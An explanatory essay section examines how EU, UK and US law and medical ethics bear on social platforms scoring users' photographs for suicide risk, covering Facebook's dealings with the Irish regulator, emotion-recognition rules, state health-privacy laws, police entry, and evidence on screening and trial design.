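**Explicit consent** is the clearest route. The user must expressly agree to a specified purpose and be able to withdraw consent as easily as she gave it. Agreeing to general terms of service would not meet this standard. In the 2023 Meta case, the Court said users must be free to refuse particular kinds of processing without giving up the whole service, though the company may offer an equivalent version for an appropriate fee. Consent could support a setting that users switch on for themselves, but it could not cover a platform's other users or the friends who appear in the pictures. A parent must authorise consent to online services for children under 16, though each country may lower that age to as little as 13.

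Express consent is only one of the exceptions to the EU's ban on processing health data, so VICE News oversimplified in 2017 when it reported that Facebook would need such consent from each of its 250 million EU users before offering its suicide-detection service there. The other exceptions, however, are weak grounds for scanning everybody's photographs.

In the 2023 case, the Court narrowly interpreted the exception for **data that the user has manifestly made public**. Users must have clearly chosen, for instance through privacy settings they understood, to show the information to an unlimited number of people. That excludes Instagram pictures shared only with friends. Even when a user posts a picture publicly, they have published only what it shows, not a depression score inferred from it.

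Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, won a related ruling in Case C-446/21 (2024). The Court held that his mention of his homosexuality at a public panel discussion did not entitle Facebook to use other data about his sexual orientation, gathered from outside the platform, to personalise advertising. Someone who writes in a public post that she has depression has made that fact public, so a system that reads such posts would have a better claim to the exception for data a person has made public than a model that infers depression from the colours of a picture.

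**Vital interests**, meaning interests essential to someone's life, justify processing health data only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. The standard example is an unconscious patient. A call to the emergency services about someone attempting suicide on a live stream could qualify, because the person may be unable to decide and there is no time to ask. The scan that comes before such a call is harder to defend, because a platform can ask users for consent beforehand.

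Article 6 has its own vital-interests basis for ordinary personal data, which does not require that the person be unable to consent. In its 2023 judgment, the Court held that a commercial social network could not rely on this basis to justify processing in a purely abstract and preventive way. A company that fails this test would have little chance of meeting the stricter one in Article 9.

The exception for substantial public interest best fits suicide prevention. But Article 9 also requires a basis in EU or national law, so a company cannot rely on the exception just because its goal is worthy. That law must be proportionate to its aim and include specific safeguards for the people affected.

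The GDPR's exception for health care would not help most platforms either, since it requires a professional bound by secrecy.

Even if an exception lets a platform process health data, Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone. If such decisions use health data, only explicit consent or substantial public interest can justify them. Showing a helpline number probably would not have a significant effect, but sending the police probably would. Having a person review the score may not avoid the rule. In Case C-634/21, *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if the bank that received it relied heavily on it. A score based on photographs could also be an automated decision if the reviewer has no way to check it.

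Companies that breach Article 9 risk fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR does not apply to a person who uses someone's pictures for purely private purposes. A man who asks a chatbot to assess his girlfriend's mental health from her photographs would usually be exempt, but the company that runs the chatbot would not.

### Facebook and the Irish regulator

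Facebook's European headquarters are in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads the supervision of the company under the GDPR. Facebook started using its suicide-prevention software outside the EU in 2017, and in early 2019 it told the Commission that it wanted to extend it to the EU.

The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) includes Facebook's plan as a case study. Algorithms would monitor "Facebook and Instagram users' online interactions and posts" to find people at risk of suicide or self-harm, and Facebook would then pass their details to police and voluntary organisations to intervene. The regulator's concerns included "lawful basis and adequate safeguards relating to the processing of special category data". Helen Dixon, then the commissioner, told Newstalk that Facebook's legal basis was unclear.

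Facebook answered that it would rely on "the public interest exemption under Article 9 GDPR". That exemption depends on Irish or EU law, and the case study mentions no such law that would have given a social network this role. The regulator suggested that Facebook consult public health authorities in Europe before going ahead. This was sensible because a health ministry could say whether such a system served the public and could ask for legislation to support it. Facebook agreed and acknowledged that it had more work to do. The pandemic then occupied the authorities it needed to consult, and the regulator reported that the discussions were still going on.

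In late 2020 Facebook proposed a smaller version, which would only remove content that broke its rules. The regulator had no significant concerns "so long as the processing was for the sole purpose of content moderation". Facebook launched this version in November 2020. It did not refer posts to reviewers who might offer the writer help.

Referrals stayed blocked, which looks perverse because they were the use most likely to help someone. The outcome is easier to understand given that a referral, unlike hiding a post, leads an employee to judge a person's mental state and may put that person's name in a police file.

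The restriction may well have kept some people from being referred for help. Mosseri wrote in 2020 that between August and October, Facebook's own detection had found more than 80% of the American accounts it referred to local organisations and emergency services. If that share were similar in Europe, reports from worried friends would have picked up fewer than a fifth of the people the full system could refer. But the figure counts only referrals, so it doesn't measure how many people needed help.

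The Irish regulator handled the plan through routine supervision, and its report describes no formal ruling. It therefore never decided whether a platform's suicide prevention could meet the public-interest exception with better safeguards. The case also did not involve risk scores from everyday photographs, which would have been harder to defend.

The compromise also depended on the purpose of the processing, which the Court's later judgments make a less secure basis. In September 2021 Instagram added a note that its algorithms "are not intended to diagnose or treat any mental health or other condition". That disclaimer may help under medical-device law, where the maker's intended use largely decides whether software counts as a device. It helps little under Article 9 after the 2023 Meta case, because the Court held that a company's aim does not matter. On a strict reading, even software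 that only deletes posts could be processing health data if its output marked the writer as suicidal.

### Why Britain allowed referrals

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, and the same restriction applied there until April 2022. Mosseri credited the start of referrals to discussions with the Department of Health and Social Care and the data protection regulator, but did not say which legal exception the company was using.

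British law offers a plausible basis for processing an inferred mental-health risk without consent. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, protecting children and at-risk adults from physical, mental or emotional harm can count as substantial public interest. An organisation can act without consent if it cannot reasonably be expected to obtain it, or if asking would undermine the protection. For adults, it must have reasonable cause to suspect that the person has care needs, is at risk of harm and cannot protect themselves because of those needs.

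A post that announces a suicide attempt could give reasonable cause for suspicion. A photograph score probably could not, because so many of its flags would be wrong. The condition also seems to apply to action for a particular individual, so it would be hard to rely on it to analyse a million people's holiday pictures in search of people at risk. The condition is looser for anyone under 18, because all children count as needing protection. A company would therefore have more legal room to scan teenagers than adults, but it would still have to show that the scan was necessary.

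### What applies in the EU in 2026

Mosseri said in 2022 that he hoped for similar progress with the Irish regulator, Meta's lead regulator in the EU. His announcement has no later update about the EU, and Meta now says it can use its detection technology to get people help "in many countries", without naming them. There is no public sign that the Irish regulator has approved the full system, though Meta may have changed its practice without announcing it.

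In the meantime, Meta has extended its search alerts to supervising parents in the EU, according to Digital Watch's *Meta expands AI-powered teen safety protections across its platforms*. Alerts about conversations with its chatbot started in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. Meta planned to offer them to supervising parents everywhere by the end of 2026, according to its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations*, and The Irish Times' *Meta to alert parents if teens ask AI chat bots about suicide* (2026) gave the same date for Ireland.

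The employee's review of each flagged chat resembles the step that Instagram left out of its EU launch in 2020, except that the result goes to a parent who already supervises the account. A record that a named 15-year-old has talked about wanting to die reveals something about her mental health, so the legal question is the same one Facebook faced in 2019. Meta's announcement does not name an exception under Article 9. The company could perhaps rely on consent if the teenager had understood and accepted the alerts when supervision began.

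EU law does not require platforms to look for suicidal users. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life, but attempting suicide is generally not a crime in EU countries. The Act also bans platforms from targeting adverts by profiling people with special category data, such as health data. A platform that calculated depression scores therefore could not use them to choose who sees adverts for gambling or loans.

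### Emotion recognition under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems that infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data (data that software has extracted from physical or behavioural characteristics, such as the face). Whether the rules cover a photograph-based risk score depends on how the model works.

Reece and Danforth's Instagram model uses features such as colour and likes, none of which involves inferring an emotion from a face or body, so the emotion-recognition rules would probably not apply to it. They are more likely to apply to Badian and colleagues' model, which scored pictures against captions such as "a photo of a sad person". That involves judging from someone's appearance how that person feels. The developer could reply that the system's purpose is to estimate suicide risk, and that sadness is only one of 24 inputs. Suicide risk is not obviously an emotion,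 but the rules also cover intentions, which would include an intention to die.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 support the broader reading. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The guidelines list a system that detects burnout or depression at work or in education as an example that the exception does not cover. They are not binding, and the Court of Justice has yet to interpret the definition.

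| System | Probable position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Depression score from colour, brightness and likes | Outside the emotion-recognition rules |
| Score that reads sadness from faces, on a social network | Allowed, but people must be told; high-risk duties to follow |
| The same score, used by a school or employer | Banned unless a medical or safety reason applies |
| Scan of pupils' written work | Outside the emotion-recognition rules, because text is not biometric |
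| Any score used to price life or health insurance | High-risk, whether or not it uses faces |

The duty to inform people has applied since August 2026, but the EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems on data quality, risk management and human oversight. The European Parliament approved the delay in June as part of a package of amendments, which its *AI Act* (2026) presents as simplification that keeps the law's main provisions. The new dates are December 2027, which applies to emotion recognition, and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

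A developer could avoid the emotion-recognition rules by dropping the captions about people, though this would probably make the model less accurate. The model would still need an exception under the GDPR, which applies whether or not the model uses faces.

### The proposal to amend the GDPR

The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR itself in November 2025, in a separate part of the same simplification programme, known as the Digital Omnibus. An earlier draft, leaked that month, would have limited much of Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact. This would have removed inferred depression scores from special protection and undone much of what the Court decided in 2022 and 2023. The Commission left this change out of the published proposal.

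The proposal would still allow AI developers to process some special category data that remains in their training material despite efforts to avoid it. A company could not easily use that exception for suicide screening, because it would be producing the health data on purpose. The exception might make it easier to train a general image model on photographs that happen to reveal illness, and anyone could later use that model to guess at people's mental health.

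National governments agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had proposed to narrow (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 2026). Their text would also clarify the rules for pseudonymised data, which an organisation has made harder to link to a person (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), argues that the governments would make data easier to use, often at the expense of privacy.

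None of this is law yet, because the governments must still negotiate with the Parliament. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament paused its own talks because its largest political group was split. The changes to the definition would make little difference to a platform that scores its own users, since it knows who they are. They could matter more to a company that buys photographs or scores without names attached.

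### Why HIPAA leaves platforms out

Whether American health-privacy law protects information depends first on who holds it. HIPAA's privacy rule applies to health insurers, most health-care providers, clearing houses that process medical bills, and contractors that handle patient data for them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Here's why Facebook's suicide-screening tool is used in the US* gives this as the reason the rule does not cover data created by Facebook's algorithm. HIPAA would protect a suicide-risk score that a hospital calculated from a patient's photographs, but not an identical score that a social network calculated from the same photographs. The rule would apply to a platform only if it did the work on behalf of a hospital or insurer.

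The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers part of the gap by acting against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 it made the online counselling service BetterHelp pay $7.8 million for sharing customers' data with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising after promising to keep it private. The FTC's case is strongest when a company has broken a promise, so it would be harder to act against a platform that disclosed in its terms that it estimated users' mental health, although the FTC could still argue that the practice was unfair.

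### State laws on inferred health data

Unlike HIPAA, Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers information that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health, whichever company holds it. The definition expressly includes health information that a company derives from non-health information, including through algorithms or machine learning. The Act also counts inferring health data as collecting it. A depression score calculated from a user's birthday pictures is therefore health data that the company has collected, even if the user never mentioned her health.

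A company needs consent to collect such data unless the data are necessary to provide something the customer asked for. A person who opened an account to share photographs did not ask for a mental health assessment. The company must get separate consent to share the data and a signed authorisation to sell them. The Act's exceptions include security incidents, fraud and illegal activity, none of which covers a user at risk of suicide. A platform would therefore need Washington residents' consent to scan their photographs for suicide risk, even if its aim was to save lives.

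The Act does not count information as personal if people have lawfully made it available to the general public. A platform might cite this exclusion for public photographs. The better answer is probably the same as in Europe, that the user published the photograph but not the risk score inferred from it, though the Act's text leaves room to argue otherwise.

Other states protect inferences in different ways.

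| Law | What it covers | Permission needed | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, My Health My Data Act | Data that identify health status, including inferred data | Consent, unless needed for a requested service | The attorney general and individuals |
| Nevada, SB 370 | Data a company uses to identify health status, including inferred data | Consent, unless needed for a requested service | The attorney general |
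| Connecticut, Data Privacy Act | Data a company uses to identify a health condition or diagnosis | Consent | The attorney general |
| California, Consumer Privacy Act | Inferences used to build a profile of someone | None in advance; people can see and delete data and limit some uses | State agencies, with private suits only for data breaches |

Private lawsuits could make Washington's law the most powerful of these, but people sue under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which requires an injury to "business or property". Someone who was only frightened or humiliated by a false depression score might therefore have no claim for damages, though someone who lost a job over it might. In the first private case, filed in February 2025, a customer sued Amazon over location data from phone apps. New York's legislature passed a broad health-privacy bill in early 2025, but the governor vetoed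 it that December.

An Illinois law on biometric data lets people sue a company that scans the geometry of their faces without written permission. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a man who had never used Facebook sued because its software had analysed his face in pictures uploaded by friends. A federal appeals court ruled against him because the numerical "face signatures" that Facebook created for non-users could not identify anyone. For the same reason, the law would probably not cover a model that estimated only whether a bystander looked sad.

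Other new state laws require companies to look for suicidal thoughts. Operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express such thoughts, including referral to a crisis service, in New York since November 2025 and in California since January 2026. From July 2027, operators in California must also report each year how many such referrals they made. Lawsuits add to the pressure on companies. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that its systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but the company had not intervened.

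These laws apply to what a person tells a chatbot, and they require companies to respond by giving that person information. They do not require anyone to search photographs. A company could comply by showing a crisis line during the conversation, without storing a risk score or telling anyone else.

### Calling the police and entering a home

The federal Stored Communications Act normally stops online services in the United States from disclosing the contents of people's private messages. A company may disclose them to the authorities without the user's permission if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it to do so without delay, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. A reviewer who has read a message about an imminent suicide attempt would easily meet that standard, but one who has only a score from photographs probably would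 not.

In *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment lets police enter a home without a warrant if they have an objectively reasonable basis for believing that someone inside is seriously injured or about to be. In *Caniglia v. Strom* (2021), which began when a woman asked police to check on her husband, the Court refused to recognise a broader right to enter homes as part of general community care.

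In *Case v. Montana* (January 2026), the Court upheld police officers' entry into the home of a man whose former girlfriend had told them he was threatening suicide on the phone. The officers had seen further signs of danger through the windows before they went in. The Court said that officers do not need the "probable cause" required for a criminal search, but they still need an objectively reasonable belief.

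A platform's report could contribute to such a belief if it quoted a message in which the user said what she was about to do. A report that an algorithm had found a year of gloomy photographs would not give officers comparable evidence. They could still knock and ask to come in, and a frightened person may agree without knowing that she can refuse.

England sets a similarly high threshold. Police may enter a home without a warrant to save "life or limb", but in *Syed v DPP* (2010) the High Court held that concern for someone's welfare was not enough. The Mental Health Act lets police take a person in crisis to a place of safety, but not from inside a private home. There, officers normally need a warrant that a mental health professional has obtained from a magistrate.

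## Can screening without being asked be justified?

Scoring people's photographs for suicide risk is unlawful in some places and lawful in others, which does not settle whether it is right. If it saved many lives, lawmakers would have good reason to allow it. The best case for screening people who have not asked for it has five steps:

1. Many people at risk of suicide never tell a clinician.
2. Their photographs contain a usable sign of that risk.
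3. Anyone who can prevent a death at small cost should try.
4. Acting on the sign prevents deaths.
5. No less intrusive method does as well.

Anyone who accepts all five claims has to accept at least some screening without consent. There is good evidence that people stay silent, but hardly any that acting on a flag prevents deaths.

### People who never tell a clinician

A clinic that waits for patients to say they are suicidal will miss most of the people who die by suicide. *Leveraging Reddit for Suicidal Ideation Detection* cites a meta-analysis of 71 studies in which nearly 80% of people outside psychiatric settings who died by suicide had not revealed their intentions when asked. *Reading Between the Signs* (Blum, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than two-thirds of people who die by suicide have had no contact with mental health services in the previous year.

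These figures describe people who died, though. Most people who say they are not suicidal are telling the truth, so a screener cannot use silence to decide whom to look at. People also have reasons for staying silent. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, cite research in which 40% of crisis-line callers with suicidal thoughts named fear of hospitalisation as a barrier to getting help. Screening that can end in a police visit could deepen that fear.

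Whether photographs predict suicide risk well enough to be useful depends on how the predictions are used. In Badian and colleagues' sample, a person flagged from their photographs was about 2.7 times as likely as the average participant to be at high risk. Text gives a similar improvement over chance when the writer has not yet mentioned suicide. Blum and colleagues trained a model on a Dutch youth forum to predict, from earlier posts, who would go on to write about suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The model found 71% of those users, and 10% of its flags were correct, compared with 4% for random guesses. Among the roughly 7,500 users in the data, that is about 200 correct flags and 1,800 false alarms.

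Blum and colleagues accept so many false alarms because they think that missing someone at risk is far worse than checking a wrong flag. That is reasonable on their forum, which belongs to a children's helpline that agreed to the research. Young people go there for support, so a check could be as simple as a kind reply. Nobody can check a score from someone's holiday pictures so gently, because that person has not started a conversation about how they feel.

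### Who has a duty to look

If a passer-by meets a stranger who is plainly about to take his own life, nearly everyone would agree that she ought to help. Halsband and Heinrichs (2022), in *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence*, explain this with conditions from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. One person has a duty to rescue another if:

- the other person risks losing life, health or something similarly basic
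- the rescuer's action is necessary to prevent the loss
- the action will probably prevent it
- the action would not place a significant risk, cost or burden on the rescuer
- the expected benefit to the other person outweighs any harm or cost to the rescuer

Halsband and Heinrichs then imagine Dave, whose company maintains bridges and uses cameras to check them for damage. The cameras sometimes show a person in crisis. Dave must then call the emergency services, as anyone must, but he doesn't have to watch for such people day and night or run a rescue service. By the same reasoning, a social network should report an emergency it comes across but has no duty to search for one.

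A photograph score is much weaker evidence than Dave's camera image. Dave can see somebody in danger, whereas most of the people the photograph model flags would be well. The conditions were also designed for one rescuer and one victim, so they compare the benefit to the person rescued only with the burden on the rescuer. Screening also burdens the users it flags by mistake.

A company might still volunteer. In another version of the story, Dave buys better cameras, has staff watch them around the clock and goes out himself whenever someone seems to be in trouble. Halsband and Heinrichs think he may be overstepping, because he learns intimate facts about strangers without the training or the duty of confidentiality that rescue workers have. They think he should have offered his cameras and knowledge to the public authorities instead.

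They support using AI to find suicidal people on social media if outsiders can test how well it works, including for minorities, and if staff keep what they learn confidential. They think governments are obliged to create the conditions for this, and they criticise the EU for blocking Facebook's system without offering an alternative.

A platform that made its users suicidal would owe them more than Dave owes the people on his bridges. Halsband and Heinrichs considered this argument but judged the evidence of such harm too weak to support a special duty. Stronger evidence would be a better reason to change the platform than to score its users' photographs for suicide risk.

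### Whether acting on a flag prevents deaths

No published controlled study appears to have tested whether a platform's detection of suicide risk, from photographs or anything else, reduces suicide attempts or deaths. Shoib, Chandradasa and colleagues concluded in *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour* (2022) that researchers still had to find out whether Facebook's algorithm lowers suicide rates. In *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (2026), Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues found 24 studies of easily accessible help for suicidal adults. Only three tested messages to people identified online, and none of those three measured attempts or deaths.

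The most rigorous evidence from flagged users comes from Koko, an app on which people post about their worries and other users reply. Software and human moderators flagged 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis services. The app had already randomly assigned users to two groups, and in one group it also offered short messages to those who seemed unlikely to use the services. The messages addressed common worries, for example by explaining that calls to crisis lines very rarely lead to a police visit. Hours later, this group reported using crisis services 23% more often than the other.

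Only 41% of the flagged users answered the follow-up questions, and those who didn't were slightly more likely to have been at high risk. One of the three researchers had co-founded Koko. The main limitation is that the app flagged users in both groups and showed them all help, so the trial tested the extra messages and not the flagging. Spahn and colleagues describe a similar Dutch trial that offered tailored messages to people who had chosen to take an online self-test. Of those who received the messages, 33.1% used the link to a helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who received a standard text.

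Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)*, come closest to testing unsolicited messages. Over a year, they sent direct messages offering support and counselling to 12,486 users of the Chinese network Weibo whose comments their software had flagged, and 44% responded. Of 1,403 people who returned valid questionnaires, 90% reported suicidal thoughts and 69% found the approach acceptable. In the month after counselling, users wrote fewer words about death and more about the future.

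These results are weaker than they look. The researchers counted a rating of four out of seven as acceptance, although four is the middle of the scale. They had no comparison group, and people flagged at a bad moment often improve anyway. All the comments were posted under a dead woman's suicide note, where suicidal people gathered to talk, so most flags were likely to be right. A platform that messaged people because of their holiday photographs would not have this advantage.

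Even a mild response can do harm. *Impact of online mental health screening tools on help seeking* (2022) warns that websites that refer people to in-person treatment might increase active suicidal intent, and calls for large randomised trials. No platform had flagged the people in that study, but the warning is a reason to test a message that seems helpful before sending it to millions.

### Public service or medical research

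In *Ethics and artificial intelligence* (2018), Pawson, Muriello and colleagues present Facebook's own defence. Experts advise that one of the best ways to prevent suicide is for people in distress to hear from people who care about them, and the paper argues that Facebook is unusually well placed to help because it links people to their friends. The company first relied on users to report worrying posts, then used software to rank the reports, and finally began searching for posts that nobody had reported. Pawson and colleagues say that it balanced competing values in making these decisions. In Techdirt's *The Internet Giant's Dilemma* (2019), Facebook spokeswoman Emily Cain acknowledged imperfections but said that the company had chosen "to err on the side of providing people who need help with resources".

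This defence works best when Facebook encourages a friend to get in touch. It doesn't support sending a police officer, because the experts didn't have police in mind. Ranking reports from friends intrudes much less than searching everybody's posts, and scoring a year of ordinary pictures intrudes more than either.

*Ethics, transparency, and public health at the intersection of innovation* (Barnett and Torous, 2019) argued that Facebook's suicide prevention programme should meet the same standards as clinical research. Their demands included review by outside experts and informed consent, according to CBS News. They also welcomed innovative ways to prevent suicide, according to Science Media Center's *Ethische Aspekte bei Facebooks Suizid-Prävention*. In Psychiatric News, Torous had applauded Facebook's work but pointed out that nobody had good data on its reliability.

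The comparison with research is sound. A company that assesses people's health, intervenes and uses the results to improve its system does much of what medical researchers do. Researchers also believe they are helping people, but they still have to ask permission.

A reply to Mason Marks in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* rejects both health-care regulation and an opt-in. It argues that finding someone in imminent danger is basically a job for law enforcement, not medicine, and that people should "celebrate, not denigrate" Facebook's efforts while they wait for data on actual suicide outcomes. The law enforcement argument fits a suicide attempt on a live stream, but a year of photographs shows no imminent danger.

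Barnett and Torous also proposed a personal model for each user, which would follow that person's risk over time. In The Regulatory Review's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (2019), Marks argues that this would make matters worse because Facebook would have to keep a permanent mental health profile of every user. At the time, the company said that it scored pieces of content, not users, and that it deleted scores within 30 days if they were too low to need review. Marks adds that a personal model could not predict an impulsive attempt by someone with no history of distress, and would not make up for Facebook's lack of data on outcomes. He would limit monitoring to narrow cases such as live-streamed attempts.

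The screenshot study by Jacobucci and colleagues supports part of each position, because its models needed each person's own answers to learn individual patterns. Volunteers working with a clinician might agree to answer such questions for weeks. A platform could not learn every user's patterns this way without the surveillance that Marks describes.

Crisis counsellors sometimes have to decide whether to override a person's wishes. According to Spahn and colleagues, counsellors on telephone and text services usually contact the emergency services only if the danger is imminent and they cannot agree on a less invasive safety plan with the person. A system that screens photographs would have to decide without talking to the person first.

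Ditunno, a critic of Facebook's programme, told The Daily Dot that users whose illness already distorts their sense of reality could find it "really, really damaging" to think that people were spying on them and calling the police. According to Mental Health Today's *Facebook 'robot' moderators deployed on suicide watch*, people who discussed suicidal thoughts on Twitter felt similarly about Samaritans Radar, expecting strangers to burst into their conversations with uninformed advice.

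The Daily Dot also interviewed Dan Reidenberg, the director of an American suicide-prevention charity, who disagreed and found Facebook's method more comforting than worrying. He had advised the company for years, which may have given him both better knowledge of its safeguards and a reason to think well of them.

### A stranger who studies your album

Suppose you leave a photograph album in a café. A stranger takes it home and studies a year of your pictures. He notices that many are dark and that your family rarely appears, and he rings the police to say you may be suicidal.

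Philosophers would call this paternalism, which means overriding someone's wishes for their own good. The usual defence is that most suicides result from illness that impairs judgement, so stopping one protects the person's ability to choose. Halsband and Heinrichs start from this assumption. *Suicide, Social Media, and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a handbook of philosophy, objects to treating all suicides alike. It accepts that irrational desires may lead to many of them, but argues that their motives and meanings vary widely.

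We can judge the stranger without settling that dispute. His excuse for screening you without being asked is that you can't be trusted to decide for yourself, and his only evidence for this is the album. Most people with such albums would be well, and if you are one of them, he has overridden your sound judgement because of some dark pictures.

Now suppose the album contains a note, written that morning, saying that you will end your life tonight. He should call for help, and few people would blame him for having looked. The note changes the case because it is direct evidence of immediate danger.

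Greater skill would not change the case as much as a note would. Suppose the stranger finds no note but is so good at reading albums that he is right half the time. He could still call the number you wrote inside the cover and ask how you are. Beauchamp and Childress accept paternalism only if no morally better alternative exists and the action restricts the person's autonomy as little as possible. Calling the police fails that test while he can still ask you. You might lie and tell him you are fine, but you could tell an officer the same thing.

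Finally, suppose you gave him the album and told him to ring your sister if anything in it worried him. If he rings her, he is following your wishes, and he is justified in doing so even on quite weak evidence because you accepted the risk of a mistake.

Being screened by a platform may feel less insulting than being screened by the stranger, because you gave the platform your pictures and it treats all users alike. But you gave it the pictures to show to your friends, and looking through everyone's pictures does not give a platform, or a stranger, a better reason to call the police about yours.

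### Matching the response to the danger

A yes-or-no flag does not tell anyone how urgent the danger is. *Leveraging the Web and Social Media to Promote Access to Care* argues that the effort to reach someone should be proportionate to the actual risk. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tested how well software can support this. A psychiatrist on their team sorted 516 posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people into four levels, each of which calls for a different response:

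- **Indicator:** the post mentions suicide but shows no clear risk to the writer. Information about help should be available.
- **Ideation:** the writer is hopeless or wishes not to exist but has no plan. Someone should talk with the writer, make a safety plan and arrange follow-up.
- **Behaviour:** the writer has active suicidal thoughts and shows signs of preparing to act. A clinician should assess the writer promptly.
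- **Attempt:** the writer describes a past or imminent attempt or is in acute crisis. This is an emergency.

The researchers then tested a tool from OpenAI that companies use to filter harmful text. It separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones well, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. When it had to choose among all four, its average F1 score fell to 0.40. It mainly overestimated the danger, putting 69 of the 123 Behaviour posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts in the Attempt category. A general language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.56 with instructions the psychiatrist had written, but put about four posts in ten at the wrong level.

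One psychiatrist wrote the categories, labelled the posts and wrote the instructions, so the language model's advantage may partly reflect how closely it followed his views. Two colleagues labelled 20 of the posts and never differed from him by more than one level. Nobody knows what happened to the people who wrote the posts. The results come from a forum where nearly everyone was in some distress, so they don't show how often such software would raise false alarms among ordinary users.

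A photograph score could not be used to choose among these responses. The psychiatrist relied on what people wrote about plans, preparation and timing. The average brightness of a year of pictures and the number of people in them show none of these. A higher score means someone is more likely to be at risk, but it does not show how soon the danger might come. Any response based on a photograph score alone should therefore be among the mildest.

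### Six possible designs

| Design | Consent needed | Harm of a false alarm | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help shown to everyone | None, because nobody is assessed | None, though some people may dislike the message | All users, including those a model would miss |
| Opt-in screening with a clinician | Explicit, for both assessment and contact | An unnecessary conversation, perhaps a note in a medical record | Small: volunteers with a clinician |
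| Private prompt on the user's device | A clear yes to the assessment | Worry or annoyance; others may see the phone | Users who turn it on |
| Message from the platform to the user | A clear yes to assessment and to contact | Worry, lost trust and a record at the company | Potentially every user, fewer with consent |
| Alert to a chosen contact | Explicit and in advance, naming the person | Embarrassment, a strained relationship, lost privacy | Users who have someone they trust |
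| Referral to police | Explicit, unless there is separate evidence of an emergency | Possible forced entry, confinement or violence | Limited by police time |

The main challenge to the claim that no less intrusive method works as well is that platforms could offer help to everyone. A platform could put a helpline number and a "talk to someone" button in every user's menu, so people at risk whom the photograph model would miss could find them too. There is also better evidence for the counselling itself. Spahn and colleagues report that studies of telephone and text counselling by trained staff consistently found less distress afterwards, although most of the studies had no control group.

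Defenders of screening can reply that a button doesn't help people who won't press it, and they are partly right. But identifying people doesn't solve the problem of reluctance. Only 22% of the flagged Koko users who were asked said they were very likely to use the services on the list. Screening has an advantage only if an unexpected message persuades people who would ignore a permanent button, and no study has compared the two.

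Prothro (2025), in *Social Media Suicide Watch*, combines several of the designs. The system would first tell users what it had detected, then offer to connect them with a helpline, the emergency services or a trusted person they choose. Users could also agree in advance to let it inform their psychiatrist. Prothro insists on giving users a choice partly because of an American case in which a young man told his girlfriend that he was suicidal and she encouraged him to kill himself. The plan's weakness is that it would analyse public posts before asking users for permission.

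Offering help to every user needs no special justification. Opt-in screening with a clinician and private prompts are reasonable to test on volunteers, and people who want a friend to receive an alert should be free to arrange it. There is no evidence that unrequested messages based on photograph scores are beneficial, and they harm people flagged by mistake, so a platform should not send them. It should never call the police because of a photograph score. If someone posts an explicit statement that they are about to end their life, the platform should respond to that statement.

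### What a fair trial would measure

A trial could show whether these judgements are too cautious, but it would have to be large. If 3% of flagged people would otherwise attempt suicide within a year and the response prevented one attempt in ten, researchers would need about 48,000 flagged people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of statistical significance. The photograph model flags about 17% of users, so they would have to recruit about 550,000 volunteers. A trial that measured deaths rather than attempts would need more than four million flagged people in each group.

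Only the largest platforms could recruit so many, which helps explain why university researchers have measured clicks and word counts instead, but does not excuse the platforms. Brown (2017), in *The Ethics of AI for Suicide Prevention*, quotes the data-ethics researcher Matthew Bietz, who supports using data to prevent suicide but does not want Facebook to attempt it alone. An outside team should run the trial and an ethics board should approve it. Volunteers should know that the system might flag them and that a random half of those it flags would get only the help that everyone sees. Staff should respond to explicit emergencies in both groups.

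Besides counting attempts, the researchers should interview a random sample of flagged people soon after each flag to find out which flags were wrong. They could then compare the wrongly flagged people who received a message with those who did not, asking both groups about distress, trust, conflict at home and whether they had stopped posting honestly. The researchers need both the number of attempts prevented and the number of people frightened to judge whether the system is worth having, which it might be even if it prevented ten attempts and frightened 100,000 people.

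The results should be reported separately by age, sex, ethnicity, country and existing mental illness, especially since most of the volunteers in the photograph study were women. If the system wrongly flagged 10% of the healthy people in one half of the population and 24% in the other, the overall rate would be about 17%, the same as the photograph model's, and the difference would not show in the average.

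Users should be able to reject a flag without proving that they are well. Koko let flagged users say it had misread them, and 281 of the 1,580 did so. Of those who also answered the follow-up questions, about 41% said they had used a crisis service, so some of the denials were probably untrue. The response should still stop when a user objects, because otherwise people who really are well could not end it. With the user's permission, researchers could still track their outcome without contacting them again.

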